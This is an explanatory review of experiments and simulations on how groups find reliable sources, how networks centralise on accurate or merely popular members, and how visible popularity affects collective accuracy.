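Groups can also find their better members by returning to sources that have worked. Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni (2017), in *Self-Assembling Networks*, gave each simulated agent an urn containing one ball for every agent and one for "nature". An agent draws a ball and consults the agent it represents, or investigates for itself if the ball is for nature. If it learns the truth, it puts the ball back with another of the same kind, which makes it more likely to use that source again. Agents investigating alone would succeed 50 per cent of the time on average. By the end, the average success rate was 76 per cent in groups of five and 79 per cent in groups of twenty.

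Attention was only slightly concentrated, however. In groups of twenty, agents directed an average of 5.8 per cent of their draws to each of the most reliable quarter, compared with 4.7 per cent to a typical agent. Unreliable agents had learned to consult reliable ones, so they too had good answers to pass on. When Barrett and colleagues made communication imperfect, answers lost accuracy each time someone passed them on, so it was better to ask the best agents directly. The figures changed to 9.3 and 3.3 per cent, and average success fell to 65 per cent.

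In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) applied a similar rule to real judgements from an earlier study, in which 376 Americans had estimated the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true. Each participant became an agent in the model. In every round, an agent compared its estimate for one claim with that of a peer drawn from its urn, and added a ball for whichever was closer to the truth. After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the correlation between how often agents were consulted and how many claims they had judged correctly was about 0.81. Agents identified the best judges faster when they pooled their urns, which works like a shared reputation. The result shows that real people differ enough in accuracy for the rule to work. It doesn't show that people follow the rule, because the participants never chose sources themselves.

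In this model, a peer who was once lucky stays in the urn, and Douven and Kriegeskorte call such peers "dead wood". They suggest letting agents remove a peer after about three failures. If those failures need not be consecutive, the rule would separate good peers from poor ones less well than the worked example might imply. The sources that are right 60 and 70 per cent of the time would make their third error after 7.5 and 10 rounds on average. The ratio between those times is 1.3, the same as when agents drop a source after one error. Waiting for more errors improves selection only if correct answers can offset earlier mistakes, as they do in Ito and colleagues' model.

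### When newcomers choose by popularity or quality

Ito and colleagues' agents choose replacements blindly, and quality affects only how long followers stay. In better-known models of unequal networks, members differ in how many new ties they attract. The standard example is preferential attachment. In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert add members one at a time, and each newcomer links to existing members with a probability proportional to the number of ties they already have. Members with many ties therefore gain more, which favours those who joined early.

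The number of ties then follows a power law, in which the share of members with k ties falls roughly as 1/k³. About one member in 400 would have more than ten times the average number of ties, compared with one in 22,000 under an exponential distribution with the same average. When Barabási and Albert made newcomers choose at random instead, the distribution became exponential. This exponential shape is broadly the same as in Ito and colleagues' model, but it reflects how long members have been in the network, not how well they perform.

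Newcomers can favour popular members without knowing who is popular. Vazquez (2026) points out in *Local network growth* that linking to a neighbour of a randomly chosen member favours members with many ties. Someone with 20 followers can be found through any of them, and so is more likely to be found than someone with one follower. If people who dropped a source asked an acquaintance for a recommendation, they would tend to choose sources who were already popular.

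Other models base ties on quality. In *Scale-free Networks without Growth or Preferential Attachment*, Caldarelli, Capocci and colleagues give each member a fixed "fitness" and link pairs with a probability that depends on the fitness of both. They call the result "good-get-richer". If fitness has an exponential distribution and two members link whenever their combined fitness exceeds a threshold, the number of ties per member follows a power law, even though the network does not grow and nobody considers popularity. Ito and colleagues predict that their own model would also produce a power law if agents chose new sources by reputation, but leave open whether the group would then be more accurate.

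In *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks*, Bianconi and Barabási combine the two ideas by making a newcomer's chance of choosing a member proportional to that member's popularity multiplied by its fitness. Fitter latecomers can then overtake established members, though it may take a long time. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the hundredth member to join, with a fitness of 0.9, would become as popular as a founder with a fitness of 0.45 when the network reaches about 10,000 members.

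It is hard to tell from a network's growth which of these processes produced it. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, shows that preferential attachment and a fitness model lead to the same growth equation under very general conditions. If popular members gain followers fastest, people may be following the crowd or responding to the quality that made those members popular.

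Luck can also produce widely followed members. In *Competition in Social Networks*, Anghel, Toroczkai and colleagues simulated a game in which agents choose between two options and those in the minority win. Each agent acts on the prediction of the neighbour with the best record, unless its own record is better. A few agents gained many followers, and over 90 per cent had none. The same pattern appeared when agents predicted by tossing coins, because someone always has the best record, if only by chance. But in Ito and colleagues' model, agents of equal ability would keep their followers equally long on average. Choosing the current leader is therefore more vulnerable to luck than dropping sources after repeated failures.

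### What the model leaves out

Ito and colleagues keep abilities fixed, so a source with a good record remains a good choice. *The Wisdom of the Network* (2018) reports experiments in which networks centralised on high performers but loosened slightly when the researchers changed who had good information. A long memory would slow that adjustment. With α at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, a source with a nearly perfect record that suddenly lost its skill could make six errors in a row before its followers left.

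The agents also learn the right answer after every question. A patient with a chronic illness or a voter judging an economic policy may see too few results to tell a source that is right 60 per cent of the time from one that is right 70 per cent of the time.

The questions are also unusually favourable to groups. No agent does worse than a coin toss, and the agents' own views err independently, so the group has no shared bias. The model therefore can't show whether rewiring would help a group whose members mostly lean the same wrong way. Its agents also choose between two answers instead of averaging numerical estimates, so they can't adjust slightly towards a source, which is how A gained most of the influence in the group of three.

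The model puts no limit on attention, so an agent with 30 followers serves each of them as well as an agent with three does, whereas real experts have limited time. All agents use the same threshold and give each source's answer the same weight as their own. Ito and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may have less reason to consult others, and that a group with some independent members would make better use of its collective knowledge.

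## What happened when experimental groups could choose whom to follow?

In experiments where people could see each other's results and change whom they followed, networks centralised on high performers and collective estimates improved. The most detailed evidence comes from two experiments with about 1,400 people, reported in *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues, 2020). It is less clear how much of the improvement came from centralisation, because people also changed their estimates less in response to others when their own were accurate. That can help a group even if nobody changes whom they follow.

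### A game of guessing correlations

Almaatouq and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and placed them in groups of 12. In each of 20 rounds, participants estimated the correlation between two variables in a scatter plot, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (all points on a straight line). They earned more money for more accurate estimates.

All members of a group saw plots with the same true correlation, but some plots were harder to read because they had fewer points, outliers or a curved pattern. The quality of each member's plots stayed the same for ten rounds. At round 11 the researchers reshuffled plot quality among members, so someone who had been seeing clear plots might now see poor ones. They told nobody how good anyone's plots were. High performers were therefore mostly people with better information, and who they were changed halfway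 through.

The first experiment had 719 participants and three conditions. Members of solo groups worked alone. In static networks, each member followed three people chosen at random and kept them throughout. Dynamic networks started the same way, but members could change whom they followed after every round, up to a limit of three people. In both kinds of network, members gave an initial estimate, saw the estimates of the people they followed, and could revise their own while watching those people revise theirs. Participants then received performance feedback.

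The second experiment, with 702 participants, used only dynamic networks and varied the feedback. Depending on their group, participants received no feedback, saw only their own results, or saw everyone's. Solo groups again served as a baseline, this time without feedback.

### What rewiring and feedback added

The table shows how much each change reduced the average absolute error. The "adapted" rounds are 6–10 and 16–20, after members had time to find good sources.

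| Comparison | Individual error, all rounds | Group error, all rounds | Individual error, adapted rounds | Group error, adapted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic instead of static network | −17% | −18% | −36% | −40% |
| Own results instead of no feedback | −7% | −11% | −21% | −29% |
| Everyone's results instead of own only | −20% | −16% | −32% | −29% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 7 and 11 per cent reductions from seeing one's own results, measured over all rounds.

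The 18 per cent reduction is about 0.03 on the correlation scale, which implies that group error fell from roughly 0.17 to 0.14. The reduction was 0.043 in the adapted rounds, which implies about 0.018 in the other ten, so most of the benefit came after members had some experience of one another. The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. The 2018 version of *The Wisdom of the Network*, an earlier account of the same 719 participants, reported a 34 per cent reduction in group error over all rounds, but it expressed errors relative to those of the solo groups and used a different statistical model.

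Some of the improvement came without rewiring. According to the later version's supplement, group error was 0.047 lower in static networks than in solo groups, and a further 0.031 lower in dynamic networks. Talking to three random people thus accounts for about three fifths of the total gain over all rounds, and about half in the adapted rounds.

The dynamic groups in the first experiment and the full-feedback groups in the second played under identical rules, so the researchers treat them as a replication. Their group errors differed by only 0.001 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.019 to 0.021), so the accuracy of dynamic networks replicated fairly well. The evidence for their advantage over static networks comes only from the first experiment, because the second had no static networks.

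### Did the networks centralise on the right people?

When members could see everyone's results, they mostly followed those who were doing well, and the correlation between a member's follower count and cumulative score was 0.62. The correlation was 0.3 when members saw only their own results and 0.2 when they saw none, so people had some idea of who was accurate even without scores.

The score shown to others was based on a member's final estimate, made after consulting others, so it did not measure only the member's own judgement. A member with poor plots could earn a good score by following well-informed people. Anyone who followed that member would get good information second-hand, but would also give more influence to someone who knew little independently. If some members earned their scores partly this way, the correlation of 0.62 overstates how well members identified those with the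 best plots.

Centralisation rose as results accumulated. The supplement to *The Wisdom of the Network* reports that dynamic groups with feedback had an average Freeman centralisation score of 0.58 before the reshuffle, which fell by 0.046 just afterwards. The networks then centralised again on the members who now had better information.

Because each member can follow at most three sources, a group of 12 can have at most 36 ties. If the group uses all 36 and everyone else follows the most popular member, she has 11 followers, and the differences between her follower count and the other members' add up to 12 × 11 − 36 = 96. The same sum for a star of 12 would be (12 − 1)² = 121, so the highest possible score for a group that uses all its ties is 96/121, or 0.79.

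Almaatouq and colleagues instead divide by (N − 1)(N − 2), which is 110 for a group of 12. That is the maximum for undirected networks, where each outer member of a star has one tie. Using it for follower counts makes every score 10 per cent too high, so a perfect star would score 1.1. This doesn't affect comparisons between rounds, but the formula for directed networks would lower the average from 0.58 to 0.53.

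If the groups used all 36 ties, a published score of 0.58 means that the most popular member had about eight followers on average, compared with three at the start. After the reshuffle, the most popular member had less than half a follower fewer. This small drop is little evidence of whether the leader changed, because Freeman's score stays the same if one leader simply replaces another.

The limit also restricts how much influence one member can gain. Suppose everyone keeps half the weight on their own estimate and divides the rest equally among three sources. After one revision, a member with k followers has an influence weight of (0.5 + k/6)/12. This is 0.08 with three followers, which is an equal share, 0.15 with eight, and 0.19 with all 11. Members could follow only one person, but those who used all three ties were consulting three good performers. The results therefore provide little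 evidence about groups in which everyone copies a single leader.

### Why following the best member cannot explain everything

The average of all 12 members in dynamic networks had 16 per cent less error than the best member of solo groups with feedback, and its errors were 39 per cent less variable. This suggests that members did more than copy the best among them, because copying alone could not have made the group better than that person.

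The best members also gained from talking to others. In the first experiment, those with the most accurate final estimates reduced their error by about 20 per cent in both static and dynamic networks. But choosing people by their final estimates favours those who happened to revise well, and only 60 per cent of the members who were best before the discussion were still best after it. When Almaatouq and colleagues chose the best members by their initial estimates instead, error fell by about 7 per cent in the first experiment and 12 per cent with full feedback in the second. Without feedback, or with feedback only on themselves, these members did not improve. The smaller figures are more convincing, though they may be slightly too low, because some members were initially best by luck and would lose some of that accuracy by taking others' advice.

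Almaatouq and colleagues propose a second mechanism, in which members move less toward others' estimates when their own are accurate. They measured this with a member's "weight on self" (one minus the weight of advice), which is 1 if she ignores her sources and 0 if she adopts the average of their initial estimates. Suppose the true correlation is 0.60. A has a clear plot and estimates 0.58, while B has a poor one and estimates 0.30. If they follow each other and both keep a weight of 0.5 on themselves, they agree on 0.44. If A keeps 0.9 and B only 0.2, their final estimates average about 0.54, and the error of the average falls from 0.16 to 0.06 without any change in who follows whom.

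In the networked groups, the weight people gave their own estimates correlated with their accuracy, and feedback strengthened this relationship over successive rounds. A member can benefit from it without being the best overall. Even the best performer misreads some plots, and if she hesitates on those, others can correct her. The researchers suggest that this relationship also explains how people chose good sources without feedback. Someone confident in her own answer can infer that a source who disagrees is probably wrong, and stop following that source.

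However, their argument that copying is not the full explanation has a gap. Members could follow three people and average the estimates they saw, and the average of several good estimates can be more accurate than the best of them. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers ranked members by their scores in earlier rounds and averaged only the top k, a method known as a select crowd. Removing the weakest members reduced both the average error and its variability until about four members remained. With fewer than that, accuracy became less reliable, and the single best member did worse on both measures. Someone who averages her own estimate with those of three good sources also combines four estimates, so a group could outperform its best member even if no one can sense when they are right.

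The static networks are stronger evidence that some members yielded more than others. Everyone in them started with three sources and three followers. If all members had given their own estimates the same weight and divided the rest equally among their sources, each initial estimate would have counted equally, and the group's mean could not have changed. But static groups were much more accurate than solo groups, and the quality of initial estimates did not differ significantly between conditions. The weights must therefore have been unequal in a way that improved accuracy.

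One possible reason is that accurate members held firm. Another is that people discounted estimates far from the others. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, reanalysed the participants' revisions and found that, under many conditions, a model in which people tend to adopt an estimate close to others fitted better than DeGroot's averaging. For example, someone who sees estimates of 0.5, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.9 would be more likely to choose 0.71 than 0.5, because 0.71 is closer to other estimates. If poor plots produced scattered errors, this tendency would improve the group's mean even if nobody knew how accurate they were. It would also explain part of the correlation between accuracy and weight on self, because accurate members would more often find their estimates close to their sources' and have little reason to change them.

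### Simulating poor feedback and fast rewiring

Almaatouq and colleagues also simulated groups in which agents average their estimates by DeGroot's rule and change sources based on performance. The agents average twice in each round, so their sources' sources also influence them. The agents' initial estimates may share a bias, unlike those in Ito and colleagues' model.

The probability that agent i drops source j is the square root of the product of their errors, each measured relative to the best agent's. If i has a relative error of 0.04 and j has one of 0.25, the probability is 0.1. If both have a relative error of 0.25, the probability is 0.25. Successful agents therefore rarely change sources, while unsuccessful ones quickly leave poor sources. When an agent looks for a new source, its probability of choosing another agent is proportional to (1 − relative error)², so it is four times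 as likely to choose the best agent as one with a relative error of 0.5. Good agents therefore keep followers longer, as in Ito and colleagues' model, and also attract more.

With accurate feedback, influence moved to the better-informed agents and errors fell, even when the initial estimates were biased. As the researchers added noise to the performance records, this advantage shrank until the networks did no better than a simple average of independent estimates. However, they tested only random noise, and feedback that consistently overrated poorly informed agents could make a group less accurate than a simple average. In the second experiment, human groups without feedback still had a group error 0.033 lower than solo groups, which again suggests that they had other ways of giving weight to accurate members.

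The simulations also show a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Agents who judged others by their latest results adapted quickly and did better when information quality changed often, while those who averaged over a longer record adapted slowly but eventually made smaller errors when changes were rare. Ito and colleagues found a similar trade-off with strict and lenient thresholds. In the human experiment, the quality of each member's plots changed only once in 20 rounds, which gave people time to learn whom to follow.

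The simulations support the experimental results only in a general way because, as Denton and colleagues point out, the researchers did not fit the simulated model to the participants' data. If people move towards clusters of opinion, a well-informed member with many followers may have little influence on them when her estimate is far from those of the other people they follow.

### What random assignment can establish

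The researchers assigned groups to conditions at random, so the first experiment shows that letting people change whom they followed improved their estimates under the experiment's rules. It doesn't directly show that centralisation caused the improvement, because how much each group centralised depended on its members' choices. Groups that centralised more may also have differed in other ways, such as how attentive their members were.

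When everyone has three sources and three followers and uses equal weights, changing who follows whom leaves the group's mean unchanged. For rewiring to improve the mean, either follower counts or weights must become unequal. Greater centralisation on accurate members is an obvious way for that to happen, but people may also have trusted sources more because they had chosen them. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

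The dynamic groups may also have differed from the static ones in more than the ability to rewire. Almaatouq and colleagues describe full feedback as fixed throughout the first experiment. But according to *The Wisdom of the Network*, people in all conditions saw their own score and the correct answer, and only those in dynamic networks saw everyone's scores. If that is right, members of static groups had less information about which of their three sources deserved attention. Testing a static network that displayed everyone's scores would show whether rewiring helped beyond providing that information. A network that changed at random would also be a useful comparison, because meeting new sources might help by itself.

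Rewiring can improve estimates even when nobody knows who has performed well, so an improvement after rewiring doesn't prove that members found the experts. In *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, Burton (2024) used simulations and an online experiment and found that algorithms could increase accuracy by rearranging the ties between members, without knowing the true answer. The effect depended on the group's initial estimates. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) likewise concluded that a network's structure cannot be judged apart from those estimates.

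The scatter-plot game also made it unusually easy to learn whom to follow. Information quality differed between members and stayed fixed for ten rounds at a time, so a good record was a reliable guide to the next round. Participants who received feedback got it after every estimate. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Dynamic Networks Improve Remote Decision-Making*, the researchers' article for managers, recommends flexible networks and frequent feedback for organisations in crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. But in a pandemic it may take months to learn whether a decision was right, and by then the people who understood the earlier problem may not understand the current one. The researchers are more cautious in their research paper, where they write that practical conclusions would require much more realistic experiments.

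### Giving a finished network to new people

A danger-signal game tests more directly whether network structure is enough. Shirado (2022), in *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, recruited 2,786 people for 180 groups, 120 of them in the main experiment. Each group had about 15 members and played four rounds. In each round a disaster might strike, and players could pay 50 cents to evacuate or stay and risk losing a dollar. Players who weren't hit by a disaster also earned five cents for every other player who acted correctly. One player, the informant, knew in advance whether the disaster would strike. The others knew that someone had accurate information, but not who.

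Players in the networks could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their followers. In dynamic networks, the software offered players a random 40 per cent of possible ties after each round, which they could add or drop once they had seen how the other person had acted. They added a tie 78 per cent of the time if that person had chosen correctly, and 51 per cent of the time otherwise. They dropped an existing tie 23 per cent of the time if the person had chosen correctly, and 49 per cent of the time otherwise. Unlike the scatter-plot game, this one did not limit players to three sources, and the networks became denser.

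About half the players chose correctly in the first round. By the fourth, 59 per cent did so in groups without communication, 67 per cent in static networks and 77 per cent in dynamic ones. Players improved mainly when a disaster was coming. At first, only about a fifth of players evacuated in time, partly because false reassurances spread through the networks. The proportion then rose by 22 percentage points without communication, 33 in static networks and 47 in dynamic ones.

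Shirado's significance tests for the fourth round compare each kind of network with groups that could not communicate. The difference between dynamic and static networks is less certain. The published confidence intervals imply a difference of about 10 points, with a plausible range from roughly −1 to 20. The experiment is therefore consistent with Almaatouq and colleagues' finding but does not firmly confirm it.

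Two further conditions give better evidence about causes. In one, with 20 groups, Shirado chose a new informant every round, so a player's good record did not show who would be well informed next. Players followed almost the same rules for adding and dropping ties, and the networks had similar density and distances between members. But informants no longer attracted more followers than other players, and performance improved less.

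In the other condition, Shirado placed 567 new people in the 40 networks that players had built by the final round. The new informant took the original informant's position, which usually had many followers. When a disaster struck, the newcomers did much worse than the experienced players had in the same networks. They did no better than those players had in their own first round, so inheriting a network centralised on the informant gave them no measurable benefit.

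The newcomers lacked both experience of the game and a history with their sources. Players who had lived through disasters became more willing to send warnings and to evacuate, even when they received the same signals. To separate the effects of experience and history, a researcher would have to place experienced players in a network that other people had built. Repeating the transfer with numerical estimates would also be useful. In the danger game, a player had to decide whether to trust one warning among many reassurances, whereas someone who routinely averages three sources might benefit from good ones without knowing that they are good.

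### Leaders without assigned ties

Hierarchies also appear when the experimenter assigns no ties. *Emergence of leader-follower hierarchy among players in an on-line experiment* (Tóth, Palla and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which 30 to 50 players estimated the number of circles in an image over 40 rounds. In each round, a player could look up the previous answers of up to ten others. The correct number changed only once every five rounds, so a previous answer was often still useful. Players saw what share of the answers they had received from each adviser had been correct, but not the adviser's overall record.

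In seven normal games, players saw their chosen adviser's real answer. In two control games, the software showed an answer drawn at random from all the players, so the choice of adviser made no difference. Tóth and colleagues measured hierarchy with a formula much like Freeman's, but instead of counting each player's followers, they used the share of players that someone's answers could reach in two steps. Hierarchy increased in the normal games and stayed roughly constant in the controls. The correlation between a player's position and score was 0.52 in the normal games and 0.14 in the controls.

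The controls are valuable because most players did not notice any difference in them. Free choice alone, or the habit of returning to familiar people, would have produced similar hierarchies in both kinds of game. The evidence is still limited, since there were only two control games, and all nine games involved the same three sets of players, each playing over three days. The result suggests that Ito and colleagues were right on one point, that people can build a hierarchy from their private experience of their sources, without a public ranking.

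NYU Tandon's *In Small Groups, People Follow High Performing Leaders* (2019) describes a smaller face-to-face experiment in which everyone could see everyone else. Groups of five estimated the number of dots that appeared on a screen for half a second. After all members had chosen an answer, the screen displayed their choices and past performance, and they had ten seconds to change their minds. The researchers drew a network tie between two people whenever one switched to the other's answer.

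Over ten rounds, members relied increasingly on social information, and good performers gained influence. People copied good performers even when the majority had chosen something else. Only about 5 per cent of changes were to an answer that nobody had given. These ties measure influence more directly than those in the scatter-plot game, which record only whose estimates a person could see. But some of the switches they count may not be copying, because a person who reconsidered and reached the correct answer independently would appear to follow whoever had already chosen it.

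In the main experiment, the researchers scored members on their final answers, so a person could build a good record by copying well. In an additional experiment, they displayed scores for first answers, which members gave before any copying. These scores better indicate who can judge the number of dots independently. A similar display in the scatter-plot game could show how much of the leaders' popularity depended on accuracy gained by copying.

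Shinnosuke Nakayama, the study's lead author, contrasts these small groups with large crowds, which he expects to follow the majority. The experiment did not test this, because all its groups had five members. Tóth and colleagues' games had up to 50 players and still produced hierarchies. Group size may matter less than whether people can keep track of who has been right, which a coloured tile on the screen made easy in these larger games.

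## What changes when people can see who is popular?

When people can see who is popular, each new follower gives others another reason to follow the same person. A few members can then gain most of the influence in a group even if they are no more skilled than anyone else. In experiments, whether popular people deserved their influence depended largely on how easily others could check their skill directly.

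### One leader among equals

Morgan and colleagues first simulated this feedback in a population whose members did not differ in skill. Each of 400 agents had a fixed, random position on a surface and started with its own belief. In every step, an agent either invented a new belief or copied someone's. No belief was better than any other. An agent's prestige was the number of times others had copied it, with recent copying counting for more. The probability that agent i copied agent j was proportional to

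(1 + Pⱼ)ˢ · exp(−d·Dᵢⱼ),

where Pⱼ is j's prestige, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two agents, and d sets how much distance matters. The exponent s is the sensitivity to prestige. At s = 0, agents ignore prestige. At s = 1, an agent's weight rises in proportion to 1 + P, and above 1 it rises faster than that.

A sensitivity slightly above 1 is a tipping point because small leads in prestige shrink below it and grow above it. At the slowest rate of fading the researchers tried, an agent that attracts one copier per step settles at a prestige of about 5.5. Suppose another agent has 10 per cent more prestige, which makes its value of 1 + P about 8.5 per cent higher. At s = 1, it attracts 8.5 per cent more copiers, too few to maintain a 10 per cent lead, so the lead shrinks. At s = 1.5, it attracts 13 per cent more, and the lead grows. The break-even point is about s = 1.2.

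The simulations gave similar results. Without a distance penalty, influence became highly unequal once the sensitivity passed about 1.25. At 1.5 or more, the whole population deferred to one agent whose only advantage was an early lead. Preferential attachment, in which agents gain new ties in proportion to their popularity, corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1, which is too low to produce this outcome.

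Distance weakened the effect of prestige, because popular agents had less influence over those far away. When agents were not very sensitive to prestige, however, distance made influence slightly less equal, because agents in crowded spots attracted more copiers. Morgan and colleagues treat distance as a stand-in for anything else that affects whom people copy, such as kinship. Over the range they tested, sensitivity to prestige explained 58 per cent of the variation in the Gini coefficient, and distance explained 1 per cent.

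### Choosing one of ten people to copy

To measure how sensitive real people are, the researchers recruited 800 participants online and put them in 80 groups of ten. In each of 50 trials, participants saw 80 blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. The majority colour always had 42 dots, and people were right about 65 per cent of the time. They worked alone for the first ten trials. In the other 40, they made their own judgement and then had to copy one group member's.

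A table showed how often others had copied each member so far and how accurate each member had recently been. Depending on the group, the accuracy column covered the last 1, 3, 5 or 10 trials. It counted only initial judgements, so it measured a member's own skill, unlike the scores in the scatter-plot game. The table was anonymous and its order changed every time, which kept participants from following a familiar name. Participants earned money for correct judgements, both their own and those they copied.

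The estimated sensitivity to prestige was 2.76, well above the level at which one agent took over the simulated population. Someone copied twice as often as another member gets about 6.8 (2^2.76) times as much prestige-based weight. The estimated sensitivity to accuracy was 22.35, so someone who was right in eight of the last ten trials gets about 20 times as much accuracy-based weight as someone who was right in seven.

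One group member's copy count can be many times another's, while their recent accuracy usually differs by only a few correct answers, so people need a much higher sensitivity to tell members apart by accuracy. The eightfold difference in sensitivity therefore does not mean that participants cared eight times as much about accuracy. The overall weight on each cue is a separate estimate. The table gives the ratio of the two weights and the share of a typical participant's choice that each cue accounts for. Chance accounts for the remaining 2 to 5 per cent.

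| Trials in the accuracy column | Weight on prestige relative to accuracy | Share from prestige | Share from accuracy | Mean Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 75% | 22% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 39% | 56% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 29% | 69% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 28% | 70% | 0.51 |

Participants relied mostly on prestige when they could see only one trial, and mostly on accuracy when they could see more. The shift was gradual, which suggests that people blend the two cues instead of switching from one to the other.

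The Gini coefficient for how often others had copied each member averaged 0.47, the same inequality as in the earlier example of ten people whose follower counts ran from 9 down to 0, where the top two had half of all followers. Random copying over 40 trials would have produced only about 0.08. ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026) reports that in many groups, one or two people were shaping most decisions within minutes. However, every group could see the copy counts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the inequality the counts caused.

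### Equally unequal, but less deserved

When participants could see ten trials, prestige was a fair guide to skill. A member whose accuracy was one standard deviation above the group's average ended up with about 50 per cent more prestige than a member of average accuracy. When participants could see only one trial, the difference was about 8 per cent, with a plausible range from −2 to 19 per cent, and several members with low skill became popular. Yet influence was equally concentrated in both cases, with a Gini coefficient of 0.51.

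Morgan and colleagues suggest that the cause of the inequality depended on how good participants' information was. Participants with good information converged on whoever was most accurate, while those with poor information converged on whoever was already popular. The evidence that inequality was the same at every level of information is limited, since each level had only 20 groups and the coefficient was lower for groups that saw three trials.

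Copy counts could have made up for the poor information by pooling many people's observations over many trials, but only if followers kept using what they observed themselves. Suppose A is right 75 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. On any one trial, there is a 30 per cent chance that only A is right and a 15 per cent chance that only B is. If one of them leads after the first trial, it will therefore be B a third of the time. Over 40 trials, A would have more correct answers about 90 per cent of the time, and B only about 6 per cent. If people copy whoever leads after the first trial, the count grows but includes no evidence from the other 39 trials.

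### Would natural selection favour following the popular?

The researchers also let sensitivity evolve in simulated groups of 20. Agents inherited their sensitivities to prestige and accuracy, and the relative weight they put on each, with small random changes. Those who deferred to more able members had more offspring. After 5,000 generations, sensitivity to prestige was around 3 and sensitivity to accuracy around 20, close to the values for human participants. The simulation predicted that both sensitivities would rise slightly as accuracy information improved, and a reanalysis of the experiment confirmed this.

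The simulation and the data differ in the relative weight given to the two cues. Simulated agents always evolved to put more weight on prestige, whereas participants did so only when they could see a single trial. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people have learned to be wary of prestige because in real life it can come from things unrelated to skill, a possibility the simulation excluded. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

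The agreement on accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. Once sensitivity is very high, raising it further hardly changes whom an agent chooses, so in early versions of the model sensitivity climbed and then drifted at random until the researchers added a small penalty for it. The result for prestige is more informative, though it still depends on the assumptions that agents must always copy someone and that only deference creates prestige.

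### From unequal influence to accurate answers

Participants had to copy someone, so the experiment measured whom they preferred to copy, not how often they would have chosen to copy at all. In the creature game, where copying was optional, players copied little in any one round. Influence could be much less concentrated if people could keep their own answer when they distrusted every available leader.

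*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reports a 100-question quiz in which 269 participants could choose to copy other players. In the first 40 questions, some groups saw other players' scores when they chose to copy, while others saw only arbitrary player numbers. In the last 60, players who chose to copy could see either how often each person had been copied in the first part or another piece of information. They preferred the copy counts to player numbers if the earlier copying had been based on scores. They showed no preference for the copy counts if the earlier copying had been based on player numbers, or if they could see the scores themselves. People can therefore ignore popularity that doesn't reflect performance, at least when they have just taken part in the copying that produced it.

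Morgan and colleagues mainly measured inequality of influence, so their experiment provides less evidence about accuracy. A rough calculation from their estimates suggests that, if members' accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the people whom participants copied would be about four points more accurate than average when ten trials were visible, and less than one point more accurate when only one was. Copying popular people would therefore help individuals a little when information was good and hardly at all when it was poor.

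As with Ito and colleagues' agents, this could still make a group's majority decisions less accurate. If ten people were each right 65 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 83 per cent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. If they all copied one member who was right 75 per cent of the time, the group would be right only 75 per cent of the time. Voting would help less if most members misjudged some of the same displays. Morgan and colleagues call unequal influence adaptive in the sense that it benefits followers, which is compatible with worse collective decisions.

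### Eight histories of the same songs

Watching one group can't show whether its leader was bound to win or merely lucky. The best-known attempt to run the same contest many times used songs instead of people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 visitors, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. In each of two experiments, some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others were placed in one of eight separate "worlds" and could also see how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 participants, and all songs started with no downloads (*Supporting Online Material*).

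Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more from world to world than chance differences between independent groups would explain. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

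Popularity mainly affected which songs people tried. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that popularity made no material difference to whether people downloaded a song once they had chosen to listen to it. Listeners can judge a song within minutes, but undeserved popularity could last longer where quality takes more time to judge.

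### Early votes on comments

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a field experiment that tested the effect of an early advantage by randomly altering the early ratings of comments on a news site. Because the boosted comments were chosen at random, quality could not explain any later difference. The next viewer was 32 per cent more likely to rate a boosted comment positively, and final ratings were 25 per cent higher on average. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments and that boosted comments were 30 per cent more likely to reach a very high rating.

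Negative ratings had no such lasting effect. They attracted more negative ratings, but also positive ones from readers who apparently wanted to correct them, and the two roughly cancelled out. Positive ratings had an effect for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the music researchers, suggested to MIT News that positive and negative ratings might have had different effects because the tone on that site was generally positive.

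In his own summary of the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) concludes that at least part of the boost came from people changing their opinions. He reports little evidence that it came from attracting more generous readers. The asymmetry matters for copy counts, which can only rise. People who think a popular member is overrated can copy someone else, but they cannot vote the count down.

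### When does false popularity correct itself?

A large early advantage can still disappear. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) points out that a worse option keeps its share only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least equal to that share. In one laboratory game he reviews, people had to guess which of two urns a ball had come from. When about 90 per cent of earlier players had chosen the wrong urn, 77 per cent of those who followed also chose it. The earlier choices had a strong influence, but because 77 per cent is less than 90 per cent, the wrong urn's share still tended to fall as more people played.

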